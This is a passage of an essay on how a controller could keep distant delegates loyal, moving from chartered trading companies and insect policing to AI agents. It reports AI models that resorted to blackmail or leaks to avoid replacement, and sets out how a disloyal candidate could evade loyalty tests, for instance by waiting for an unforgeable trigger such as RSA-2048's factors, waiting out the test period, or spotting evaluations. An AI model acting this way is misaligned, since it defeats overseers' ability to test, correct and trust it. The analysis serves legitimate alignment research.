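So far the centre has punished only the guilty. *Managing Agency Problems in Early Shareholder Capitalism*, by Silverman and Ingram, studies transatlantic ships between 1744 and 1785. When a ship sank, was captured by privateers or arrived too late to sell its cargo well, its owners could seldom tell whether the captain had done badly or been unlucky. Some captains owned part of their ship, which gave them a stake in the outcome whoever was to blame. If a centre with evidence this poor punishes loyal governors with probability q, deterrence depends on p − q rather than on p alone. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the largest gain from disloyalty that immediate punishment can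 deter falls from 16 to 10.

### Agents months away from their employers

Merchants and trading companies have long employed agents whom they could not reach for months, so their history offers a precedent for interstellar colonies, which nobody has yet run. In *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, Carlos and Nicholas (1990) argued that the Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs in what is now northern Canada, understood the problem of controlling overseas managers and used contracts, control systems and a suitable social structure to limit it. They were disagreeing with historians who had argued that the chartered companies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries could not control such managers because letters took so long.

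The company's main worry was private trade, in which its employees bought furs for themselves. *Covenant Servants* (Stephen 2009) prints the contract that John Agnew, a surgeon, signed in 1776 for three years at £40 a year. If he traded privately or broke any other term, he would lose all the wages the company still owed him and pay a further £80 plus damages. The company could keep the wages without going to court.

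Some men also had a bonus to lose. Anthony Henday, a labourer and net maker, signed on in 1757 for five years at £20 a year, with another £20 at the end if the company was satisfied with his behaviour (Stephen 2006, *Masters and Servants*). This worked much like Becker and Stigler's bond, except that Henday didn't have to put up the money in advance. He did have to trust the company to pay, and the company seems to have cared about that trust. In 1690 it gave one of its governors £10 that he said a senior member had promised him, although nobody could find the promise in the company's books.

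The threat of losing wages is useless if nobody finds out about private trading, so the company encouraged its men to inform on each other. Stephen quotes an oath from 1718 in which each man at York Fort swore to report any private trader he knew of. Two cases had come to light in 1674 because seamen talked, one of whom was an accomplice, and in 1736 the company offered informers half a crown for every gallon of smuggled brandy. Geography helped too, because Hudson Bay had few places to land goods in secret and officials could easily search ships entering London.

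All of these devices depended on the men going home. Most of the men came from Britain, would look for their next job there and had to sell their furs through London. A man who planned to spend the rest of his life on the bay and sell to somebody else would have had much less to fear from the London office.

It is harder to say how well the system worked. Carlos and Nicholas (1993), in *Managing the Manager*, calibrated a model of the company's agency problem with data from its records, which gave economists a rare chance to test the theory. But the company could record only the private trade it heard about, and a case Stephen describes suggests it missed a lot of it. In 1770 the company stopped paying its officers for furs they had trapped themselves, and instead gave them higher salaries and a commission on the company's furs. One officer estimated that this would almost double the income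 of the men who ran the trading posts. Humphrey Marten, the chief at Albany, then confessed that he had set aside 250 to 300 marten skins every year, many of which he had trapped himself. He sent the latest batch to the company and explained that he no longer needed the extra money.

The confession strongly supports the case for efficiency wages, although Marten may have had other motives, since in the same letter he asked permission to bring his son to England. It also shows that a senior officer had been dealing on the side for years despite the oaths, penalties and informers.

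Higher pay did less for the Royal African Company, which traded on the west coast of Africa. In 1680 it banned private trade and raised its agents' salaries to compensate them. Stephen cites figures showing that the chief agent's pay rose from £400 to £1,100 a year. Private trade remained a serious problem. An agent there could sell to many European and African traders, and could easily make a living among them if the company dismissed him. In the loyalty condition, w is the difference between what the agent earns in his post and what he could earn after losing it, so the raises achieved less than the salary figures suggest.

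The English East India Company took nearly the opposite approach and let its employees trade for themselves. In its early decades, according to Stephen, a top-grade agent earned £100 a year plus the profits on £200 of private investment. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, finds that private trade, aided by the company's resources, and the threat of dismissal made the contracts work. Salaries and the bonds employees posted before they left served little purpose. A dismissed employee also lost his private trade, which was apparently worth far more to him than his salary.

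The company may even have gained from unauthorised private trade. In *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (2006), Emily Erikson and Peter Bearman reconstruct more than 4,500 of its voyages between 1601 and 1833 and map which ports the ships connected each season. They argue that captains who sailed between Asian ports for their own profit unintentionally built a dense trading network for the company. Their data show where the ships went but not how much the captains took, so the company might have done better with honest captains. Still, the captains resemble the capable governor of the previous section, who is worth having despite her slight bias.

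Julia Adams argues in *Principals and Agents, Colonialists and Company Men* (1996) that English traders undermined the Dutch East India Company's control over its employees in Asia by giving them an alternative to the company. The employees had always traded illegally, but for a long time they depended on the company to get their fortunes back to the Netherlands. In the eighteenth century, the English traders gave them another outlet for their goods and another way to send money home.

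Unlike these companies, a singleton starts with no rivals, so a governor who falls out with the centre has nobody else to work for. This advantage could disappear quickly, because the first colony to rebel successfully would become an alternative trading partner for all the others. A controller might therefore reasonably spend much more on suppressing its first rebel than the rebel's star system is worth.

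### Punishment by neighbours

Merchants can also deter cheating without a central office. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) and *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean whose letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. A merchant in Egypt might ship goods to an agent in Sicily and wait months to hear what they had sold for. According to Greif, an agent who cheated one Maghribi merchant could expect all of them to refuse to employ him until he had paid compensation. Greif describes an agent in Jerusalem who was accused of embezzlement, after which merchants as far away as Sicily would no longer deal with him.

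This makes the punishment much larger, because the agent loses his future business with all the merchants rather than just one. Each merchant can therefore pay his agents less and still trust them. Even a merchant who had never met the victim had a reason to join in, because an agent whom the others already shunned had little future business to lose and was more likely to cheat his next employer. Greif adds that the agents were usually merchants who needed agents of their own, and those agents could cheat a known cheat without damaging their own reputations.

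The arrangement depended on letters that spread news quickly and on a group small enough for everyone to know its members. It may also have depended on courts more than Greif allows. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie's *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2012) re-examines the letters and finds that merchants used the legal system, but finds little evidence that the whole group ever shunned anybody. Greif rejected this reading. Collective punishment is sound in theory either way, but the Maghribi traders are disputed evidence that it worked in practice.

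A singleton would benefit greatly from collective punishment because it would shorten the delay between a deviation and its punishment. Suppose the colony 10 light-years from the centre has neighbours only 4 light-years away and values their inventions as much as the centre's. If a deviation again goes unnoticed for a year, the neighbours' transmissions stop arriving in year 9 instead of year 21, and the largest gain from deviating that the punishment can deter rises from 5.4 to about 10. The danger is that colonies able to punish one of their number together could also unite against the centre.

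### Where incentives fail

The figures for very patient delegates look reassuring, but they apply to a one-off gain. A governor who takes over the colony for good gains something every year, and the more patient she is, the more that is worth to her. Suppose independence would bring her an extra x a year forever, and the worst the centre can do is stop her reward. Independence is then worth x/(1 − δ). Her patience increases the prize and the punishment in the same proportion, so it cancels out except for its effect on the delay, and she stays loyal only if

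x ≤ p × δ^T × w

With p = 0.8, δ = 0.999 and a delay of a century, x has to be below about 0.72w, so the centre must pay the governor more than about 1.4 times as much each year as she could get by taking the colony. It cannot raise that sum from the colony if she could keep everything the colony produces. It would have to offer something the colony couldn't make, such as the discoveries of a much larger civilisation. A young colony might well value those more than its independence, but an old one with plenty of its own scientists probably wouldn't.

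The centre can do better if its force can retake the colony. The governor then risks losing x as well as w, and with the same numbers the limit rises from 0.72w to about 2.6w. But a rebel whose machinery doubles every year will have outgrown almost anything the centre could send long before the force arrives. A governor who expects this will treat p as close to zero, whatever the centre's record of catching deviators.

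The threat also fails against a delegate that wants nothing the controller can withhold. A delegate that cares only about turning its own star system into telescopes needs supplies from the centre at first, so it may behave perfectly until it has its own mines and factories. After that, the threat of dismissal no longer deters it. The threat of destruction may not deter it either if it has copies elsewhere that will carry on the work.

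A controller faces the same problem with any delegate that expects to stop dealing with the centre soon. The trading companies could hold back wages until the end of a contract because their men wanted to spend the money in Britain. Colonists who never come back have no such payment to wait for, and their grandchildren may have no ties to the centre.

### Whether incentives work on AI agents

A controller's delegates may well be AI systems. The legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement would work on them, because he argues that all three assume an agent much like a human.

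Incentives work by appealing to self-interest, which an AI agent may not have. It doesn't necessarily care about money, so a share of the profits may give it no reason to work harder. Agents also don't always fail because of bad motivation. Kolt gives the example of a customer service agent that misstates a company's policy because it has met an unfamiliar situation, and no bonus would give it the knowledge it lacks. Honest errors like this, which the first section described, should matter less as AI agents become more capable, though a delegate in a new star system will meet more unfamiliar situations than most.

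Monitoring is difficult because people cannot keep up with agents that are much faster and far more numerous than they are. Other AI systems could monitor the agents, but Kolt points out that these systems may have the same faults. Even perfect monitoring would only reveal misconduct, and somebody would still have to punish or prevent it. Enforcement is no easier, since an agent that doesn't value money or freedom has no reason to fear fines or prison, and a capable agent may resist being switched off.

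A designer could respond by building agents that do care about money or freedom. Kolt thinks this might backfire, and cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who observes that an AI program that cares about its own resources has a conflict of interest whenever it works for somebody else. The designer would have created the problem that agency law exists to solve. An agent that valued its freedom would also have a reason to resist shutdown.

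In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) are more optimistic about the economists' tools. They consider systems in which a supervising AI divides a task among other AI agents and combines their answers. The supervisor cannot read everything the agents see without giving up the benefit of delegating. They answer the objection that real agents don't behave like the rational ones in economic models by arguing that the models may suit AI agents better than they suit people, because developers explicitly train AI agents to optimise an objective.

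They also put AI researchers' worries about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, into economic terms. An agent that misbehaves now and hides it is a case of moral hazard, while one that behaves well to win trust it plans to use later is a case of adverse selection. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better monitoring, or rewards tied to results, can discourage hidden misbehaviour, but only better screening will catch an agent that is waiting to use the trust it has won.

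The paper's worked example understates the cost of incentives. A gold miner can work hard, which raises his chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. A good find brings his employer $2,000 and a poor one $500. The paper concludes that a $100 bonus for a good find will make him work hard, and that the employer's expected profit will rise from $1,000 to about $1,433. But a lazy miner also collects the bonus when he makes a good find. Given the paper's own figures for how much the miner dislikes effort and values money, the bonus would have to be $900 to make him work hard. Expected profit would then fall to $900, so the employer would do better to let him be lazy. The mistake weakens the suggestion that the right incentive is easy to find. It doesn't refute the case for treating AI systems as principal-agent problems, since the corrected example is still an ordinary one, much like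 the café owner who puts up with early closing.

Evidence on what AI agents want suggests that Kolt is only partly right. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments by Anthropic in which models in simulated companies faced replacement. In some cases, models from every developer tested resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These agents apparently had something to lose, but the threat of losing it made some of them behave worse, because they could attack the people making the threat. A distant colony that learns it is about to lose its privileges might react the same way.

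A designer could, in principle, make a delegate want something the centre can supply without using any resources, such as messages that only the centre can sign. The centre could then make w as large as it liked and cut it off with no delay beyond light travel time, and the delegate would value the next message more than any star system. But the delegate would also have a strong reason to capture the centre and force it to sign messages forever. If designers can choose what the delegate wants, they might do better to give it the controller's goals.

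## Building delegates that have no wish to deviate

Rewards and punishments take the delegate's wishes as given. The café owner has to offer her manager a £400 bonus because he would rather take it easy. If she could build a manager without that wish, she could stop paying the bonus.

Robin Hanson asked why advanced AI should escape the agency problems of ordinary organisations. Paul Christiano replied that an AI "avoids agency costs because it was designed by the principal to specification" (quoted in Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*). Christiano had set out the background in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), where he argued that people are the most important resource in the world today and that nobody controls what the next generation will want. An owner who needs a successor has to choose among candidates who only partly share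 her aims, so each handover moves her fortune a little further from her purposes. If owners could decide what machines want, an owner could design a manager with exactly her own values, and that manager, or copies of it, could stay in charge indefinitely. Christiano found this plausible but far from certain.

Hanson was unconvinced. In *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* (2017), he observed that more capable social and technical systems tend to be larger and more complex, and that such systems lose more to agency costs, coordination failures and old design choices that nobody can undo. Their "values" are also harder to locate in any small part, because many parts influence what they do. He suspected Christiano of drawing conclusions from the description "very smart" alone, much as medieval thinkers drew conclusions about God from the premise that God is perfect.

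The disagreement is partly about where a mind keeps its goals. If a delegate's goals are stored in one small file that the rest of it uses, a designer can write, read and copy them. If they are spread through everything the delegate knows and does, as they seem to be in the human brain, teaching it something new might change what it wants.

Hanson's trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because firms and governments consist of people with their own interests, so their record can't separate the effects of complexity from those of self-interest. Large computer programs are a better test, since nothing inside them has interests. Complexity gives them bugs rather than disloyalty, although a bug in a delegate's goals could do as much harm as a rebellion. Tomasik points out that computers often obey people completely, but he thinks erratic behaviour may become more common when software learns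 its goals instead of getting them from a programmer. He also quotes a later piece in which Hanson accepts that designers may be able to build AIs whose values are small, modular and insulated from the rest of the system.

### Four designs

A controller that runs on a computer can copy itself. Nobody then has to write down its goals, because the copy has all of them, including any the controller could not have put into words. The commenter in *Rogue ASI Can't Stay Aligned to Itself* who wanted to send one copy to each star system relied on this.

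A human government has no such option, but it might send uploads of its officials, also called emulations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, expect emulations to carry over human goals in great detail, but they also see two faults. People's goals are partly about themselves, and people's values shift for reasons that a designer would want to exclude. Exact copies of the controller have drawbacks too. A copy is as capable as the controller, which makes it the most dangerous rebel the controller could create. It also has all the controller's weaknesses, so an argument that could turn one copy against the centre could probably turn every copy that heard it.

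For a narrow job, such as running a mine, the same commenter proposed trimming the copy to the minimum that the job needs and running several trimmed copies that watch each other. A trimmed copy needs fewer resources and can do less damage. But if Hanson is right about where values are located, nobody can remove half of a mind and be sure that its values remain intact. A designer who deletes a mining delegate's knowledge of medicine might also delete its understanding of why it must not vent fumes near the settlement. The controller should therefore treat a trimmed copy as a new mind and trust it no more than any other new mind.

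The controller could also design a new mind that shares its goals, without the self-interest that a copy might inherit. This requires solving what AI researchers call the alignment problem, making an AI system want what its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this may be very hard, but argue that an institution with no rivals faces an easier version. It can forbid everyone else to run unaligned systems, so its own don't have to be competitive, and it can spend years studying how a single design works internally. Human-level ability would be enough. The delegate's goals also only have to be close to the intended ones. A delegate that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction can disagree with its makers about borderline cases as long as it stops flagrant violations.

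That last concession suits a singleton with a few rules to enforce. A singleton that wants every star put to a particular use can tolerate less error, because a small difference in goals would affect everything a colony builds.

The remaining design is an obedient delegate, which wants to do whatever the controller wants. It needs only a fair idea of what the controller's goals are, and it asks when it is unsure.

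### Asking the centre or knowing the answer

An institution with complicated goals can have one central source interpret them and build delegates that follow its interpretations, or it can give every delegate a full understanding of the goals. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively favour central interpretation, as far as the speed of light allows.

One advantage is that the centre can devote a great deal of effort to getting each ruling right. Loyalty also becomes easier to check, because supervisors can test a delegate's predictions and its motivation separately. They can check whether it correctly predicts what the centre would say by putting the same case to the centre. They then have to find out whether it is motivated to act on its prediction, which is a more precise question than whether its values match a complicated set in every respect.

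Central rulings also keep delegates from quarrelling. Suppose the singleton's basic law requires every colony to be a democracy but doesn't specify whether copied minds each get a vote, and some colonies fill up with copies. The centre can choose one rule for all the colonies. If the colonies decide for themselves, some will give every copy a vote and others will give each family of copies a single vote, and each side may sincerely think the other has abolished democracy. Finnveden and colleagues worry that such small differences could cause conflicts much more damaging than a doubtful ruling.

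Delegates that obey a central interpreter have a single point of failure. One proposed safeguard is to have several interpreters, who settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling. This protects against a mistake by one interpreter, but an enemy who captured the whole centre would still command every obedient delegate. Delegates that shared the original goals would keep pursuing them even after the centre fell.

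The case for obedience weakens with distance because asking takes longer. Suppose a delegate that acts on its own guess about the controller's wishes is wrong with probability e, that a wrong guess costs L, and that each year of waiting costs w. The delegate should ask if the wait costs less than the expected mistake, so if

w × 2d/c < e × L

Suppose a delegate guesses wrong one time in twenty when it doesn't ask the controller, and a mistake does 100 times as much harm as a year's delay. Asking is then worthwhile only if the answer comes back within five years. This limits it to colonies within 2.5 light-years, and no star but the Sun is that close. If a mistake does 1,000 times as much harm as a year's delay, the limit rises to 25 light-years. A distant delegate might therefore ask before it launches a colony of its own but not before it opens a mine.

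The farther an obedient delegate is from the controller, the more often it has to guess, and its guesses are only as good as its knowledge of what the controller wants. At a great enough distance, it needs to understand the controller's goals as well as a shared-goal delegate would, and being able to ask adds very little. Obedience therefore suits a delegate on Mars, which can get an answer within the hour, but a colony on the far side of the galaxy needs goals it can apply without help.

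Colonies have an intermediate option. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing an institution's goals as one or more minds that can wake up, hear a case and give a judgment. A colony ship could carry such a judge, so the delegate could ask its questions on board instead of sending them home. The colony would keep the useful separation between working out what the goals require and wanting to comply, but it would lose coordination, since judges in different star systems might rule differently on the same question. For civilisations that meet after a long separation, Finnveden and colleagues propose a procedure, fixed before departure, for settling any differences that have developed between them. This assumes that the goals themselves have not changed, which is a separate problem.

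### Copies that compete with each other

Even a perfect copy may turn against its original if their shared goal refers to whoever holds it. For example, a controller may want "that I hold power". Its copy has a goal with the same wording, but "I" now refers to the copy, so the two want incompatible things. Philosophers call such goals agent-relative. The goal "that as many telescopes exist as possible" is agent-neutral, because it describes the same state of the world whoever holds it.

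Suppose a controller makes two copies, B and C, and gives each a star system with 100 units of resources. An attack uses up 10 of the attacker's units and destroys 60 of the defender's, leaving 40 to capture. If both attack, each uses up 10 units and loses another 50 in the fighting.

| | B holds | C holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Only B attacks | 130 | 0 | 130 |
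| Only C attacks | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Both attack | 40 | 40 | 80 |

If each copy wants to hold as many units as possible itself, attacking is better for B whatever C does. B gets 130 units rather than 100 if C is peaceful, and 40 rather than nothing if C attacks. C reasons in the same way, so they fight and end up with 80 units between them. If both instead want there to be as many telescopes as possible, only the total number of units matters, and neither has any reason to attack. Even if C attacked, B would do better to surrender than to fight back, because that would leave 130 units for telescopes instead of 80. But an attack would also strongly suggest that C no longer cares about telescopes.

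Exact copies with the selfish goal might still keep the peace. If B is sure that C will make the same decision it does, it only needs to compare the first and last rows of the table, and 100 is better than 40. But this reasoning requires the copies to be in nearly identical positions, and conditions in two star systems soon differ. Once B has found richer asteroids or built a better fleet, it can no longer assume that C's choice will match its own.

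The remedy is to edit the goal before copying. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that even a selfish mind would want this. When A creates B and C and cares about them equally, A will usually get more of what it wants if they care equally about each other. In the example, A's descendants would have 200 units instead of 80.

The goal has to be edited carefully. If both copies want the original controller to hold power, they share an aim, but if the original dies, each could claim to be its rightful successor. A goal that describes only the outcome avoids this dispute.

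Copies that agree on the outcome may still disagree about how to achieve it. A reply in the *Rogue ASI* discussion suggested that a copy might decide it has a better way to accomplish the core goals. With the numbers above, a telescope-building B would attack only if it believed it could make more than 3.3 times as many telescopes as C from the same materials. If an attack destroyed nothing but still used up 10, believing it was 12% better would be enough. In either case, B would use fewer resources by sending C its designs by radio, and C, unlike a selfish copy, would be glad to have them.

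### Superorganisms

Shulman's paper is about emulations on Earth, and it argues that competition would favour groups of them that behave like a single organism. He calls such a group a superorganism, made up of related emulations that are each willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

The advantage comes largely from free copying and deletion. An employer could save an emulation's state when it was rested and concentrating well, then run a copy from that state for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The employer could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best pupil as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Most minds would object to being deleted, and those that didn't would produce more and outbid the others for computers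 to run on.

Some people might accept deletion because they think a close enough copy is as good as survival. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought she dies. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers sometimes accept death.

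The same technique could produce loyal officials. The controller would test one saved emulation exhaustively, then run as many copies as it needed, deleting each before its values could diverge. Shulman imagines billions of such copies staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, perhaps with one official for every resident. He notes that they could uphold a liberal constitution or an appalling and permanent tyranny. Rival superorganisms could also enforce treaties through joint inspection teams, and eventually merge into a singleton.

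Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) disputes nearly every step. In evolution and human history, loyalty has been strong within small groups and much weaker in large ones. Members of a team usually share more values than citizens of a nation do, even though nations would gain enormously from unity in war. Hanson infers that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale, because the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions and their values may adapt too. He also thinks shared values are less useful than Shulman supposes, since minds that want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly.

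Hanson objects more specifically that short-lived copies of a single mind would innovate less. Copies that spend years on different jobs learn different things, and they may be hard to merge afterwards. An organisation that keeps returning to one template gets a mind that is good on average but worse at each task than a specialist would be. He adds that evolution has already fitted people for loyal teamwork, so pushing human minds further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

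Hanson expects property rights and contracts to achieve most of the same gains. A copy could agree before its creation that it will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. He thinks Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than ours.

Hanson's alternative is weakest at the distances where a singleton most needs it, because a court ten light-years away can do little about a colony that breaks a contract. Shulman's saved states can travel with the colonists and work at any distance, as long as whoever runs the colony's computers deletes the old copies. But Hanson's worry about innovation also grows with distance, because delegates most need to learn in a new star system. Shulman expected emulations to try to form a singleton before spreading through space made coordination infeasible, so his paper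 offers little support for the idea that one could be held together afterwards.

### Ants, bees and cancer

Members of an insect colony share a common origin, yet biologists have found a good deal of conflict among them and a good deal of force used to contain it. In the LessWrong argument about singletons, one side had cited ant colonies as groups that largely avoid the principal-agent problem.

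Honeybee workers are sisters or half-sisters. They cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness, a measure of shared descent, is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to her brothers, the queen's sons. Her relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.375 if the queen mated with one male and 0.15 if the queen mated with ten. In a colony whose queen has mated many times, a worker's genes therefore spread most if she lays eggs herself and stops other workers from laying. Workers destroy each other's eggs or attack the layers, which biologists call policing.

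*Reproductive conflict in honey bees* (Visscher 1996) used genetic markers to trace eggs to their mothers. About one worker in 10,000 was laying, or five bees in a colony of 50,000, yet these few had laid about 7% of the male eggs. Other workers quickly removed these eggs. According to *Male Production*, a lecture by the biologist Francis Ratnieks, only 0.1% of the males in colonies with a queen are workers' sons. Together, the two figures suggest that a worker's egg is little more than a hundredth as likely as a queen's egg to become an adult.

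Policing also seems to explain why so few workers lay eggs. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers lay eggs where nestmates kill worker-laid eggs more effectively. The sample is small, but the result supports their conclusion that the workers' altruism is largely enforced. Enforcement is imperfect, though. In rare lineages of "anarchistic" honeybees, described in *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*, workers lay eggs with chemical marks like those on a queen's eggs, which presumably helps them escape policing.

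The bees are therefore poor evidence that kinship produces loyalty. They better fit the forum's other claim, that trouble with agents comes from separate interests which a designer could leave out. But separate interests do not fully explain policing. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* contrasts the usual explanation, based on relatedness, with the idea that egg-laying workers make the colony less productive. A 2004 synopsis, *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects*, concludes that both efficiency and relatedness matter. Colony size may matter too. In the ant species studied in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, policing appears only when colonies grow large, although relatedness stays the same.

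The clonal raider ant is a closer parallel to a fleet of copies. It has no queens, every worker can lay eggs, and nestmates are genetically almost identical, with an average relatedness of 0.99, so they have almost no evolutionary reason to compete. Yet *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant* (Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues, 2013) reports that workers dragged nestmates out of the nest, held them down, and bit and stung them over hours or days, often to death.

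The team watched eleven colonies for 13 months to find out why. The ants in a colony normally lay their eggs all at once, and when the larvae hatch, their presence shuts down the adults' ovaries while the adults forage. The victims were mostly young ants of an especially fertile type whose ovaries had stayed active. In genetic tests, the team found no difference between victims and attackers that could explain the violence. The team estimates that between 0.09% and 0.9% of all ants are attacked, too many for mutation to be the usual cause. They suggest that most victims differ in which genes are switched on, rather than in the genes themselves.

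This is a problem for anyone who hopes to secure loyalty by copying, because even perfect copies of a program can behave differently if they have different memories or have received different signals. The offending ants had the right genes but failed to respond to an instruction. Their nestmates were close enough to deal with them, but a space colony's nearest neighbours may be years away.

Mutation can also produce parasites. In 2015, Daniel Kronauer's laboratory noticed queen-like ants with wings in its colonies of the same species. Rockefeller University's *Illuminating the evolution of social parasite ants* reports that they laid twice as many eggs as their hosts and foraged less, and that a single mutation had apparently produced the whole change. They had arisen inside an ordinary colony collected in Japan in 2008 and had gone unnoticed for years. Their numbers stayed below about a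 quarter of the host population, above which the workers could no longer look after them. A controller might have just as much trouble noticing a distant colony that took a little more than its share but never enough to ruin its neighbours.

Cancer begins among cells that all descend from one fertilised egg. A cell may stop responding to the signals that limit growth, because of a mutation or a change in which genes are active, and then multiply at the body's expense. Its descendants inherit the fault, so a fault that starts in one cell can spread. Teseo and colleagues compare the ants' executions to the way the immune system finds and kills such cells. Kronauer calls the analogies "striking" in Rockefeller University's *Ant executions serve a higher purpose, research shows*. Error correction would prevent most such mutations in a digital lineage, as the forum's optimists said, but not faults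 analogous to a change in which genes are active.

In 2026, developers still fall well short of Christiano's "designed by the principal to specification". In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January, Anthropic writes that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not fit the document. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published the same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares training to growing something rather than building it. Because a fully obedient AI would serve whoever controlled it, including somebody trying to seize power, Anthropic tries to give Claude good values of its own. It also trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, because an AI that acted only on its own values would be dangerous if training had got them wrong, and oversight lets people correct them. A controller that sent such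 a system to another star would give up most of its ability to make those corrections.

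## Testing and proving loyalty before a delegate leaves

A controller that cannot correct a delegate after it leaves has to find the delegate's faults beforehand. It can test the delegate by watching how it behaves in situations where a disloyal one might give itself away. It can also try to prove mathematically that the delegate will keep to the controller's goals, however it later modifies itself.

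### Simulated crises and separate copies

The café owner can check a new manager's references and give him a trial month. A controller can test a computer program far more thoroughly, because it can copy the program, rewind it and show thousands of copies a simulated crisis. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how an institution might use these abilities to check its AI systems' loyalty.

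The basic test places the candidate in a simulated high-stakes situation. The candidate might see a colleague behaving suspiciously, to test whether it reports the colleague, or it might hold a pivotal position during an emergency. The testers would simulate such situations much more often than routine ones. Because they are usually as capable as the candidate, they can find and remove flaws in the simulation that would reveal the test, and they can recognise harmful actions.

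The test can work as long as the candidate is unsure whether the simulation is real. Suppose the testers stage 999 simulated opportunities to betray the controller for every real one, and the candidate cannot tell them apart. Betrayal then succeeds one time in a thousand and exposes the candidate the rest of the time, so it is worth trying only if the candidate values the prize at least 999 times as much as what it would lose by being exposed. This would restrain a real governor as well as a simulated one. But a candidate that can wait would do better to behave well until it recognises an opportunity as real.

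Copies also make interrogation more powerful. Finnveden and colleagues imagine what testers could learn about a person from unlimited digital copies of him. The testers could put the copies through thousands of conversations, each with a different partner, while some copies were relaxed, some under great stress and some drugged. They could leave other copies in simulated surroundings for years. Throughout, they could monitor the copies' neural activity for signs of lying. Finnveden and colleagues accept that treating human minds this way would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might also have interests that count morally.

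Questioning human suspects separately works because they cannot agree on a story, but identical copies may all invent the same lie independently. The copies therefore need different partners and moods, which give them a chance to contradict each other.

The most thorough tests would take a lot of resources, so the institution would begin with less demanding ones and continue only if it had grounds for suspicion. Testers might also read the argument that changed the candidate's goals and change their own goals too. If a few of them stay unaffected and notice, they can raise the alarm and reset everybody to an earlier state, but nobody would raise it if the argument persuaded every tester.

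If testers can also interpret the candidate's internal computation, they can find out why it behaved well in a simulation. If it was trying to work out whether it was in a simulation, presumably so that it could act differently outside one, that reveals that it is disloyal. Testers might also edit its beliefs so that it is certain nobody is testing it, then see what it does. With good enough tools, they could skip the simulation and search directly for its goals.

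A large mind might take too long for one inspector to read, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest dividing it among many AI inspectors. They point to a team at OpenAI that managed, with much effort, to understand a small part of one neural network in detail. People could never do this for a whole large network, but many copies of a human-level AI perhaps could. But each inspector might find nothing wrong with its own piece, particularly if goals are spread as widely through the mind as Hanson expects.

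All of this becomes harder if the candidate is cleverer than its testers. An institution could avoid this by never improving its AI. If it wants better delegates, Finnveden and colleagues propose making each new one only slightly stronger than the testers, and having several testers with more processing power check each of its decisions. They hope this would work but don't guarantee it. The testers can check a long calculation line by line, but they may still miss a plan that none of them could have thought of.

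### Signals that testers cannot produce

Some situations are impossible to simulate, however capable the testers are. Finnveden and colleagues' main example, which they take from Christiano, relies on the fact that two large primes are easy to multiply but can be extremely hard to recover from their product. RSA-2048, a number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge, has 617 digits and exactly two prime factors.

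Suppose a disloyal candidate resolves to behave perfectly until somebody shows it the factors of a particular large number. It can check them with a single multiplication. Unless the testers find the factors first, they cannot include this signal in any simulation. The candidate will then pass every test without having to lie or spot a flaw in the simulation.

This method would suit a conspiracy, though the example sounds contrived. If a rebel colony with enormous computers found the factors, it could broadcast them, and all delegates with the same secret resolution would know that the message was genuine and that they were no longer being tested. They could all rebel as the signal reached them.

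A candidate could also wait to rebel until the test is over. If it intends to rebel after two centuries in office, the testers have to simulate two centuries to see it happen. A computer that ran the candidate a thousand times faster than real time would finish in about ten weeks, but it would also have to simulate everything the candidate sees and everyone it talks to. Any shortcut in that simulation could show the candidate that it is not at a colony.

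Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a delegate whenever it receives an input that its testers could not have produced. In a distant colony, this requires an overseer on site. They also suggest examining a candidate delegate's internal workings to find its intentions, which works only if the inspectors can recognise them.

A candidate that deviates at random, without waiting for a signal, can also be hard to catch. If it deviates on one opportunity in a million, it has a 99% chance of passing all of 10,000 tests. If the controller then founds a thousand colonies with copies of it, and each copy has a thousand opportunities, the chance that at least one deviates is 63%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million tests in a row without a failure.

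### Candidates that suspect a test

AI models often recognise that they are being evaluated and occasionally change their behaviour in response, as Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test can be almost useless as evidence of loyalty.

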